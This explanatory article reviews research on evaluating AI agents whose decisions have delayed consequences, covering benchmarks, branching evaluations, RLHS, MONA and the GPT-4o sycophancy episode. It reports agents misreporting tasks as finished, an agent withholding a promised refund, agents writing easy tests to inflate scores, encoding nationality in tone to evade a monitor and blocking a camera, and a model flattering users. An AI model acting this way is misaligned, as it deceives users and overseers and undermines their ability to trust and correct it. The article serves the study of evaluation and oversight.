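The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, not the time the agent spends working alone. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

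METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them immediately. An agent whose horizon doubles can finish tasks that take people twice as long, but its work won't necessarily hold up for longer afterwards. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models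 than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, where models were weaker.

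*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), gives agents three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks and scores their progress every 30 minutes. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 37 tasks. The half-hourly scores show how well an early result predicts a later one within the same run. GPT-6 Astra led from start to finish, but 42% of successful runs took more than an hour to reach the solution. If the benchmark had stopped after an hour, the model Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. An agent's own report is a poor early signal, because the fastest models often reported a task as finished long before it was.

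### From passing tests to maintainable code

METR's review of 296 AI-written changes, described at the start, compared how often AI-written code passes automated tests with how often maintainers would accept it. The changes came from five models' attempts at 95 tasks in three software projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. The share of attempts that passed the tests was about 35 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would have accepted. Because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which narrowed the gap to 24 points.

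Failing the tests was a more reliable signal than passing them. METR also sent reviewers 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and they found a valid solution to only one task. The sample is small, though, and OpenAI warns that tests written for one change can reject other valid solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Test results are even less useful for choosing among an agent's drafts. Suppose the agent writes five fixes and three pass. Those three get the same score, so a selector that uses only the tests has to pick among them at random, even if a maintainer would accept only one. METR notes that its agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Acceptance rates could therefore be higher in practice.

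*Echoes of AI*, a 2025 controlled experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, examined results one stage later. It had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers.

1. Some participants added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant, and others did so without one.
2. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to new developers, who extended it without AI.
3. They compared how long the second group took and how good its code was.

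In the first step, developers who used AI finished about 31% faster, by the median. In the second, the researchers found no significant difference between code written with AI and code written without it. This is mildly reassuring about AI assistants, but people directed the AI throughout, so the result may not apply to agents that work alone. The experiment also did not test whether a passed test or a good review predicts which code will be easy to extend.

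The two 2026 studies of code survival described at the start also don't show whether the changes reviewers liked best last longer than those they barely accepted, because both compare agents' code with human code. A team that wants to use review scores as a proxy needs to know this.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Research has a similar chain, from proposal to experiment to paper to a finding that others can build on. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured two of these stages in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea written by either an AI or a human expert. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

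Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas ended up with higher ratings on many measures. Because the study covered only 43 projects, it is better evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead than that the human ideas were superior.

This resembles the surrogate paradox. Picking projects by proposal rating would have given AI ideas an advantage that they did not keep once researchers carried them out. The same proposal rating also seems to have corresponded to a lower later rating for AI ideas than for human ones, so using data on human ideas to predict later ratings from early ones would have overestimated the AI ideas. The later rating is still a proxy, since reviewers of a short paper can't know whether the result will hold up.

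*IdeaTaste* (2026) used a different later measure, the papers that researchers went on to publish. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature available in 2025, and the benchmark compared these with work published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete plans. In blind reviews, their proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on expected success. Proposals unlike any human paper did worst, so the models do not appear to have found good ideas that people had missed. However, what a field publishes within a year depends partly on fashion, and expected success is again the reviewers' opinion.

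### Judging proposals and running experiments

The results of two benchmarks seem to conflict on whether AI models have good research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that the best model was worse than human researchers at choosing between proposals, while *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model designed experiments more efficiently than human experts.

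TASTE tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals is better. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that another researcher would pick the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time.

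Almost all the models, including some that lead on general agent benchmarks, scored within two standard deviations of chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so the benchmark can't reliably rank models in this range.

TasteVal lets models act on their judgment. It has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and works as follows:

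1. The model reads the task and describes an experiment.
2. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiment and reports the results.
3. The model uses the results to design the next experiment, for up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip.
4. A program scores the final product on data that the model has never seen.

The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

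Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, but on four of the TasteVal tasks it was about as efficient as the best human attempt, with a multiplier of 1.12 (0.64 to 1.85). Differences in the models tested therefore don't fully explain the difference between the benchmarks, which also define success differently. TASTE scores a model on whether it agrees with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the experts were right. TasteVal judges choices by their measured results, whether or not an expert would have agreed with them.

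A short calculation shows how much errors in the labels could matter. Let *q* be the chance that the experts' label picks the proposal that would really turn out better, and *p* the chance that the model does. If their errors are independent, then:

agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If the experts are right 70% of the time, a model that is always right would agree with them only 70% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time would agree 62% of the time. Experts who make the same mistakes could agree with each other more often than either model agrees with them. Nobody knows how often the experts in TASTE are right, so a score of 60% could come from poor judgment by the model, errors in the labels, or both.

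The tasks also differ because a TASTE judgment is final, while a model taking TasteVal can abandon a bad idea after seeing its result. TasteVal also supplies the problem and a quick, clear score, so it doesn't measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. In METR's November tests, models worked without an automatic score to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

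Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested how much the clear score helps by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the human experts had worked with the scoring method visible. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, and the resulting scores were often a poor guide to the hidden one. An agent whose true outcome is years away also has to build a proxy, but it has no hidden score to reveal a bad choice.

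TasteVal also tests foresight directly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. Guessing that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61, on a scale based on how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures, so they can partly predict an experiment's result in advance, at least when the result takes hours to arrive.

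Other benchmarks of research judgment also stop at an early stage. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals with the soundness scores that reviewers gave the original papers. How a benchmark selects its questions can also change the result. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices between ways forward in engineering and research tasks. On engineering, their average accuracy was 58% for questions built one way and 36% for those built another way.

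### A simulated year in business

Simulated businesses are meant to shorten the wait for a late result. In Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released several generations of models.

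The agent has to stay organised through hundreds of simulated days, and a bad purchase in March can leave it short of cash in June. But the simulation runs much faster than a real year, and anything that would happen after the last day doesn't affect the agent's score. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. In a real business, that customer might complain publicly, dispute the charge or never come back. If the simulator leaves those reactions out, the agent keeps the money and gets a higher score.

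The simulator's designers also decide how demand responds to price, what suppliers will do and which surprises can occur. In a real year, a new competitor can appear, the law can change or a customer can find a loophole nobody anticipated. A high score therefore shows that the agent can run a business for a long time under known kinds of rules.

An early comparison between a simulated business and a real shop was discouraging. In the original Vending-Bench simulation, published in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the one human tested. That spring, its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and lost money, partly because it gave discounts to customers who asked and sold some goods below cost. A later phase with newer models and better tools went better. One shop can't show how well simulated profit predicts real profit,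 especially since its model and tools differed from those in the simulation. Measuring that would require comparing several agents that had each run both a simulated business and a real one.

### Which early scores have been checked

The evidence is best for the earliest steps and quickly becomes sparse after that. Startup selection also lacks this later evidence, since nobody has yet compared YC Bench's early score with exits.

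| Early score | Later result | How well the first predicts the second |
|---|---|---|
| Code passes its tests | A maintainer accepts it | Failure nearly always means rejection, but maintainers accept only a third to a half of the changes that pass |
| A maintainer accepts a speed improvement | The software runs faster | 18 of 30 accepted changes delivered it |
| A maintainer accepts the code | It is still sound a year later | No direct measurement; existing studies compare AI code with human code |
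| Experts rate a proposal | Experts rate the finished paper | AI ideas lost their early lead in 43 projects |
| A model predicts an experiment's score | The measured score | Models have closed about half of the gap to the best possible prediction |
| Experts rate a paper | The finding holds up years later | Not measured for AI-written ideas |
| Profit in a simulated business | Profit in a real one | No systematic comparison |

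## Evaluating agents whose decisions have late consequences

A software team can copy a coding agent's whole working environment just before a decision, try each option in its own copy and compare the outcomes, whereas a clinic can't rerun a pregnancy with a different embryo. The team then has outcomes for the rejected options too, so selective labels are no longer a problem and it can measure within-set accuracy directly.

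Other difficulties remain or get worse. In deployment the customer receives one version of the software, so evaluators can observe only that version's outcome. The agent may also be replaced before the results arrive, because agents are updated even more often than embryo models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. An agent trained on a score can also learn to exploit it, which an embryo can't do, so the strategic form of Goodhart's law is a constant risk.

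### Running every option

A *branching evaluation* restarts an agent from the same point many times and makes it take a different option each time.

1. Choose 50 decision points from the agent's past work, with four options at each.
2. Save the state at each point. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), a saved state includes the conversation, the state of the agent and its tools, the simulator's context and the random seed.
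3. Restore the state, force one option and let the agent finish the task. Do this ten times per option, because an agent's runs vary. This takes 50 × 4 × 10 = 2,000 runs.
4. At each point, subtract the success rate of the option the selector picks from that of the best option. The difference is the selector's loss.
5. Average the loss over the 50 points.

The next table gives invented results for one decision point, repairing a faulty module. It shows the number of successes in ten runs when the same agent continues after the choice, and when a stronger agent takes over.

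| Option | Same agent carries on | Stronger agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the module | 7 | 8 |
| Rewrite it | 4 | 9 |
| Replace it with an outside library | 5 | 6 |
| Switch the feature off | 2 | 2 |

With the same agent, picking the rewrite instead of the patch loses 30 percentage points. With the stronger agent, picking the patch instead of the rewrite loses 10 points. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) therefore defines the value of a choice only for a stated way of continuing, horizon and method of checking the result.

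Researchers differ on who should finish the task after the decision being evaluated. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the agent that made the decision continue. Training on these comparisons raised the agent's scores on three benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.4 points. *SERO* (Rong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) hands over to an expert program with privileged information, which shows what was still achievable from that point rather than what the agent would have achieved. A team that wants to predict results in deployment should use the agent that will do the remaining work there, and repeat the test with its successor if an update is due.

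The highest of four noisy averages usually overstates the best option's true success rate. If all four options succeed half the time, the luckiest one will succeed in 6.6 of its ten runs on average, so every selector will appear to lose 16 percentage points even though the choice makes no difference. The team can avoid this by using five runs to find the best option and the other five to measure the loss, although this tends to underestimate the loss slightly. The error also cancels when the team compares two selectors on the same runs.

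Adding decision points usually improves precision more than adding runs at each point. Suppose two selectors always disagree, options succeed about half the time, and the true difference in success rate between their picks varies across decision points with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The 2,000 runs then give a 95% interval of about ±10 points for the average difference. Doubling the runs per option narrows this to ±9, while doubling the decision points narrows it to ±7.

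*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used branching to decide when an agent doing simulated household tasks should continue, hand over to an expert or stop. The usual monitor predicts failure and hands over when the risk is high. Its average loss was 0.51, on a scale of success minus costs. Training the same kind of monitor to predict the value of a handover cut the loss to 0.09. The original monitor predicted failure fairly well, but in the riskiest cases handing over was best 46% of the time and stopping was best 48% of the time, so the risk alone was not enough to choose between them. In a test on 300 new tasks, a monitor trained on branched results handed over less often than the usual kind (35% against 48%), and the tasks succeeded more often (45% against 37%).

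Records of past runs can't replace the branches, as an example adapted from Zhang's survey shows. An agent rewrites half of the faulty modules it meets and patches the rest, guided by something the log doesn't contain, and every repair works. The same log fits two opposite conclusions. If the rewritten modules would have failed with a patch and the patched ones would have worked either way, rewriting is better by 50 percentage points on average. If the patched modules would have failed after a rewrite and the rewritten ones would have worked either way, patching is better by the same amount.

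Branching still can't show what happens after the simulated task ends. A team can cover a longer period by going back to a decision from a year ago and having agents build, on each branch, the features customers have requested since. That would test which design was easier to extend, though some of those requests may have depended on the original design.

### Reviewing the process and rewarding steps

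When the result is too far off to simulate, an expert can review how the agent reached its decision. For example, an engineer can check whether an agent that chose a database estimated future traffic and compared the alternatives. This review gives immediate feedback and doesn't reward careless choices that turn out well by luck. But experts often disagree about what will work, as the TASTE benchmark showed for research proposals.

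Developers also use models to score each step of an agent's work, then train the agent on those scores. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* that the wording of the question put to the scoring model matters a great deal. They trained a small agent on simulated household and shopping tasks while a second model, JEV, scored each action after seeing the whole attempt.

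| Training signal | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Final result, plus "will the task succeed?" at each step | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Final result, plus "did this action help?" at each step | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The question about success did worse because it gives nearly every action in an attempt the same score. JEV completed only 42.9% of the household tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a poor agent can be a useful judge of finished work. But this advantage comes from hindsight, which a judge doesn't have when it scores a database choice on the day of delivery.

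### Feedback after simulated consequences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People usually rate an answer before they experience its consequences, so a model can earn a high rating by raising false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delay the rating until after a simulated result:

1. A chatbot advises a simulated customer who can't see the features of the products.
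2. The customer decides whether to buy.
3. A language model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
4. The customer rates the advice.

They then tested two chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. One chatbot was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the simulated result. Utility in the table is −1 if the product fails the buyer's requirement, 0 if the person buys nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

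| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator who looked only at the first row would have found the chatbots equally good. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

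The experiment is convincing for this kind of advice, where a product either has the feature or doesn't and the simulator can look up the answer. For a choice of database or career, the simulator would have to predict a long chain of events. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough in such cases.

### Approval from an overseer who judges long-run value

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take almost the opposite approach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit at each step for all the rewards that follow, so it can learn an early move that makes a later score easier to earn. MONA removes those later rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

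- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments. In the first, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests. This gave it a high measured score, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers kept back. The agent trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did better on the tests that were kept back.

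In the second experiment, an agent summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality determined the right answer. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the agent with ordinary training learned to pass it on through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never penalised these summaries. The agent trained with MONA did not use nationality. Process review can miss this kind of signalling, because each summary looked acceptable on its own.

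The third experiment was a simple grid game in which a camera ended the task after one box went into a hole. An agent trained to look far ahead blocked the camera and scored by pushing in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended.

Exploitation returned when the researchers based approval on outcomes. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job. The agent again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to this signal. Farquhar and colleagues use this result to argue against feedback based on hindsight, including the method of Liang and colleagues.

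The two methods address different failures. A chatbot that lies about a television needs only one step to mislead the person rating it, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent this. Rating the chatbot on simulated consequences can prevent it, as long as the agent can't influence the simulation. Evaluators can use both methods and investigate the decisions on which the two judgments differ.

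An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise, and its foresight depends on the overseer's. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for more capable ones.

### Checking forecasts that can't be scored yet

An agent can also forecast its own results, and some errors in those forecasts can be detected immediately. If it gives a change a 60% chance of being sound at six months and a 70% chance of being sound throughout the first year, at least one forecast is wrong, because any change that is sound throughout the first year is also sound at six months.

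Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten such rules on language models. They measured each violation by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, then compared the violations with the models' Brier scores on questions whose answers were known. The best rule was that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. Violations of it correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively.

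Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on forecasts for questions that resolve by 2028, which researchers can use now. But the correlations between consistency and accuracy come from a small set of models, and better models may just be more consistent and more accurate. Consistency is easy to fake, since a forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, neither its accuracy nor its performance on other rules reliably improved.

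In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success by training a small model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts. This reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90% and the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, a 9.3% improvement. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed all inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%.

Consistency checks may also become less useful for comparing forecasters, because *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events well. The checks can give good reason to distrust an agent, but only weak evidence that it is right.

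### When training and evaluation share a mistake

Step scores, simulated consequences and overseer approval can serve both to train an agent and to evaluate it. In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues warn that training and evaluation may then rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If those assumptions are wrong, the evaluation will not detect the errors the agent learned from them.

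Suppose a training score and an evaluation each miss 10% of bad changes. If their errors are independent, 10 of every 1,000 bad changes pass both, but if they miss the same changes, 100 do. Training makes this worse because it pushes the agent towards the kinds of bad change that the training score misses.

Chen and colleagues call their warning a hypothesis because they found no benchmark that had demonstrably inherited an error from a training method. They add that independently built measures can still be used to check each other. Settling the hypothesis would mean building measures of progress from different assumptions and comparing them step by step. This comparison requires developers to keep full records of what their agents did.

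Meanwhile, a team can hold back measures that it never uses for training or for choosing between versions. Farquhar and colleagues discovered the easy tests only because they had kept separate tests. Liu and colleagues' success rates are also credible because the simulated environment determined success, not the model that scored the steps. Even a held-back test may contain the team's assumptions, so the team also needs real outcomes, including some it didn't expect to matter.

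### An assistant that users liked too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because those users had responded well.

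This comes close to the shared mistake that Chen and colleagues describe. The trial with users used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it rewarded much the same thing as the new training signal. The expert testers provided a separate measure, and OpenAI overruled them. In a statement quoted in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for flattery and block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

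OpenAI noticed this problem within days because the flattery was obvious. A model that gradually made people more dependent or more certain of a bad plan could pass the same checks for months. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that tests based on a single conversation miss such harm. They want providers to offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being, measured by later regret and progress towards their own goals. To limit paternalism, they would let users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and overrule its objections.

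A provider could test such a mode by randomly assigning volunteers to it or to the standard assistant, then asking both groups the same questions three months later. It should also follow up with people who stopped using the assistant, since they may have left because it helped or harmed them.

### An outcome log for deployed agents

A team that deploys an agent can start collecting the missing evidence with its next decision.

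1. Log the options. An evaluator needs to know the alternatives and the criterion before judging a choice, as *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out. The software around the agent should record them at the time, because an explanation written afterwards may leave out options the agent considered.
2. Record a forecast for the chosen option and, if possible, for the rejected ones.
3. Schedule the outcome checks, and carry them out even if nobody has complained. If the team only investigates complaints, it will count quiet failures as successes.
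4. Keep old versions available. When a new version arrives, run both on the same saved decision points, and use the old version's pick in a small random share of live disagreements. The team should also store the old version's picks in case its provider withdraws the model. Paleka and colleagues couldn't test one earlier forecasting system because a news service it relied on was no longer available.

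An entry for the choice of a database might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Database for a new payments product, 1 January 2027 |
| Options | Four, with the reason for rejecting each of the other three |
| Criterion | No lost payments and no forced change of database |
| Version | Model, instructions and tools, with a saved copy of the environment |
| Early scores | All tests passed; reviewer approved |
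| Forecast | Criterion still met after 6 months: 95%; after one year: 90%; after two years: 80% |
| Outcome checks | 1 July 2027, 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2029, by a named engineer |
| Use in training | None; this decision is in a randomly chosen fifth that the team holds back |

After a year, the team can check whether the forecasts were calibrated. If 200 decisions were each given a 90% chance of still meeting their criterion, the share that do will have a 95% interval of about plus or minus four percentage points. The team can also check whether the reviewer's approval or the test results predicted which decisions would last.
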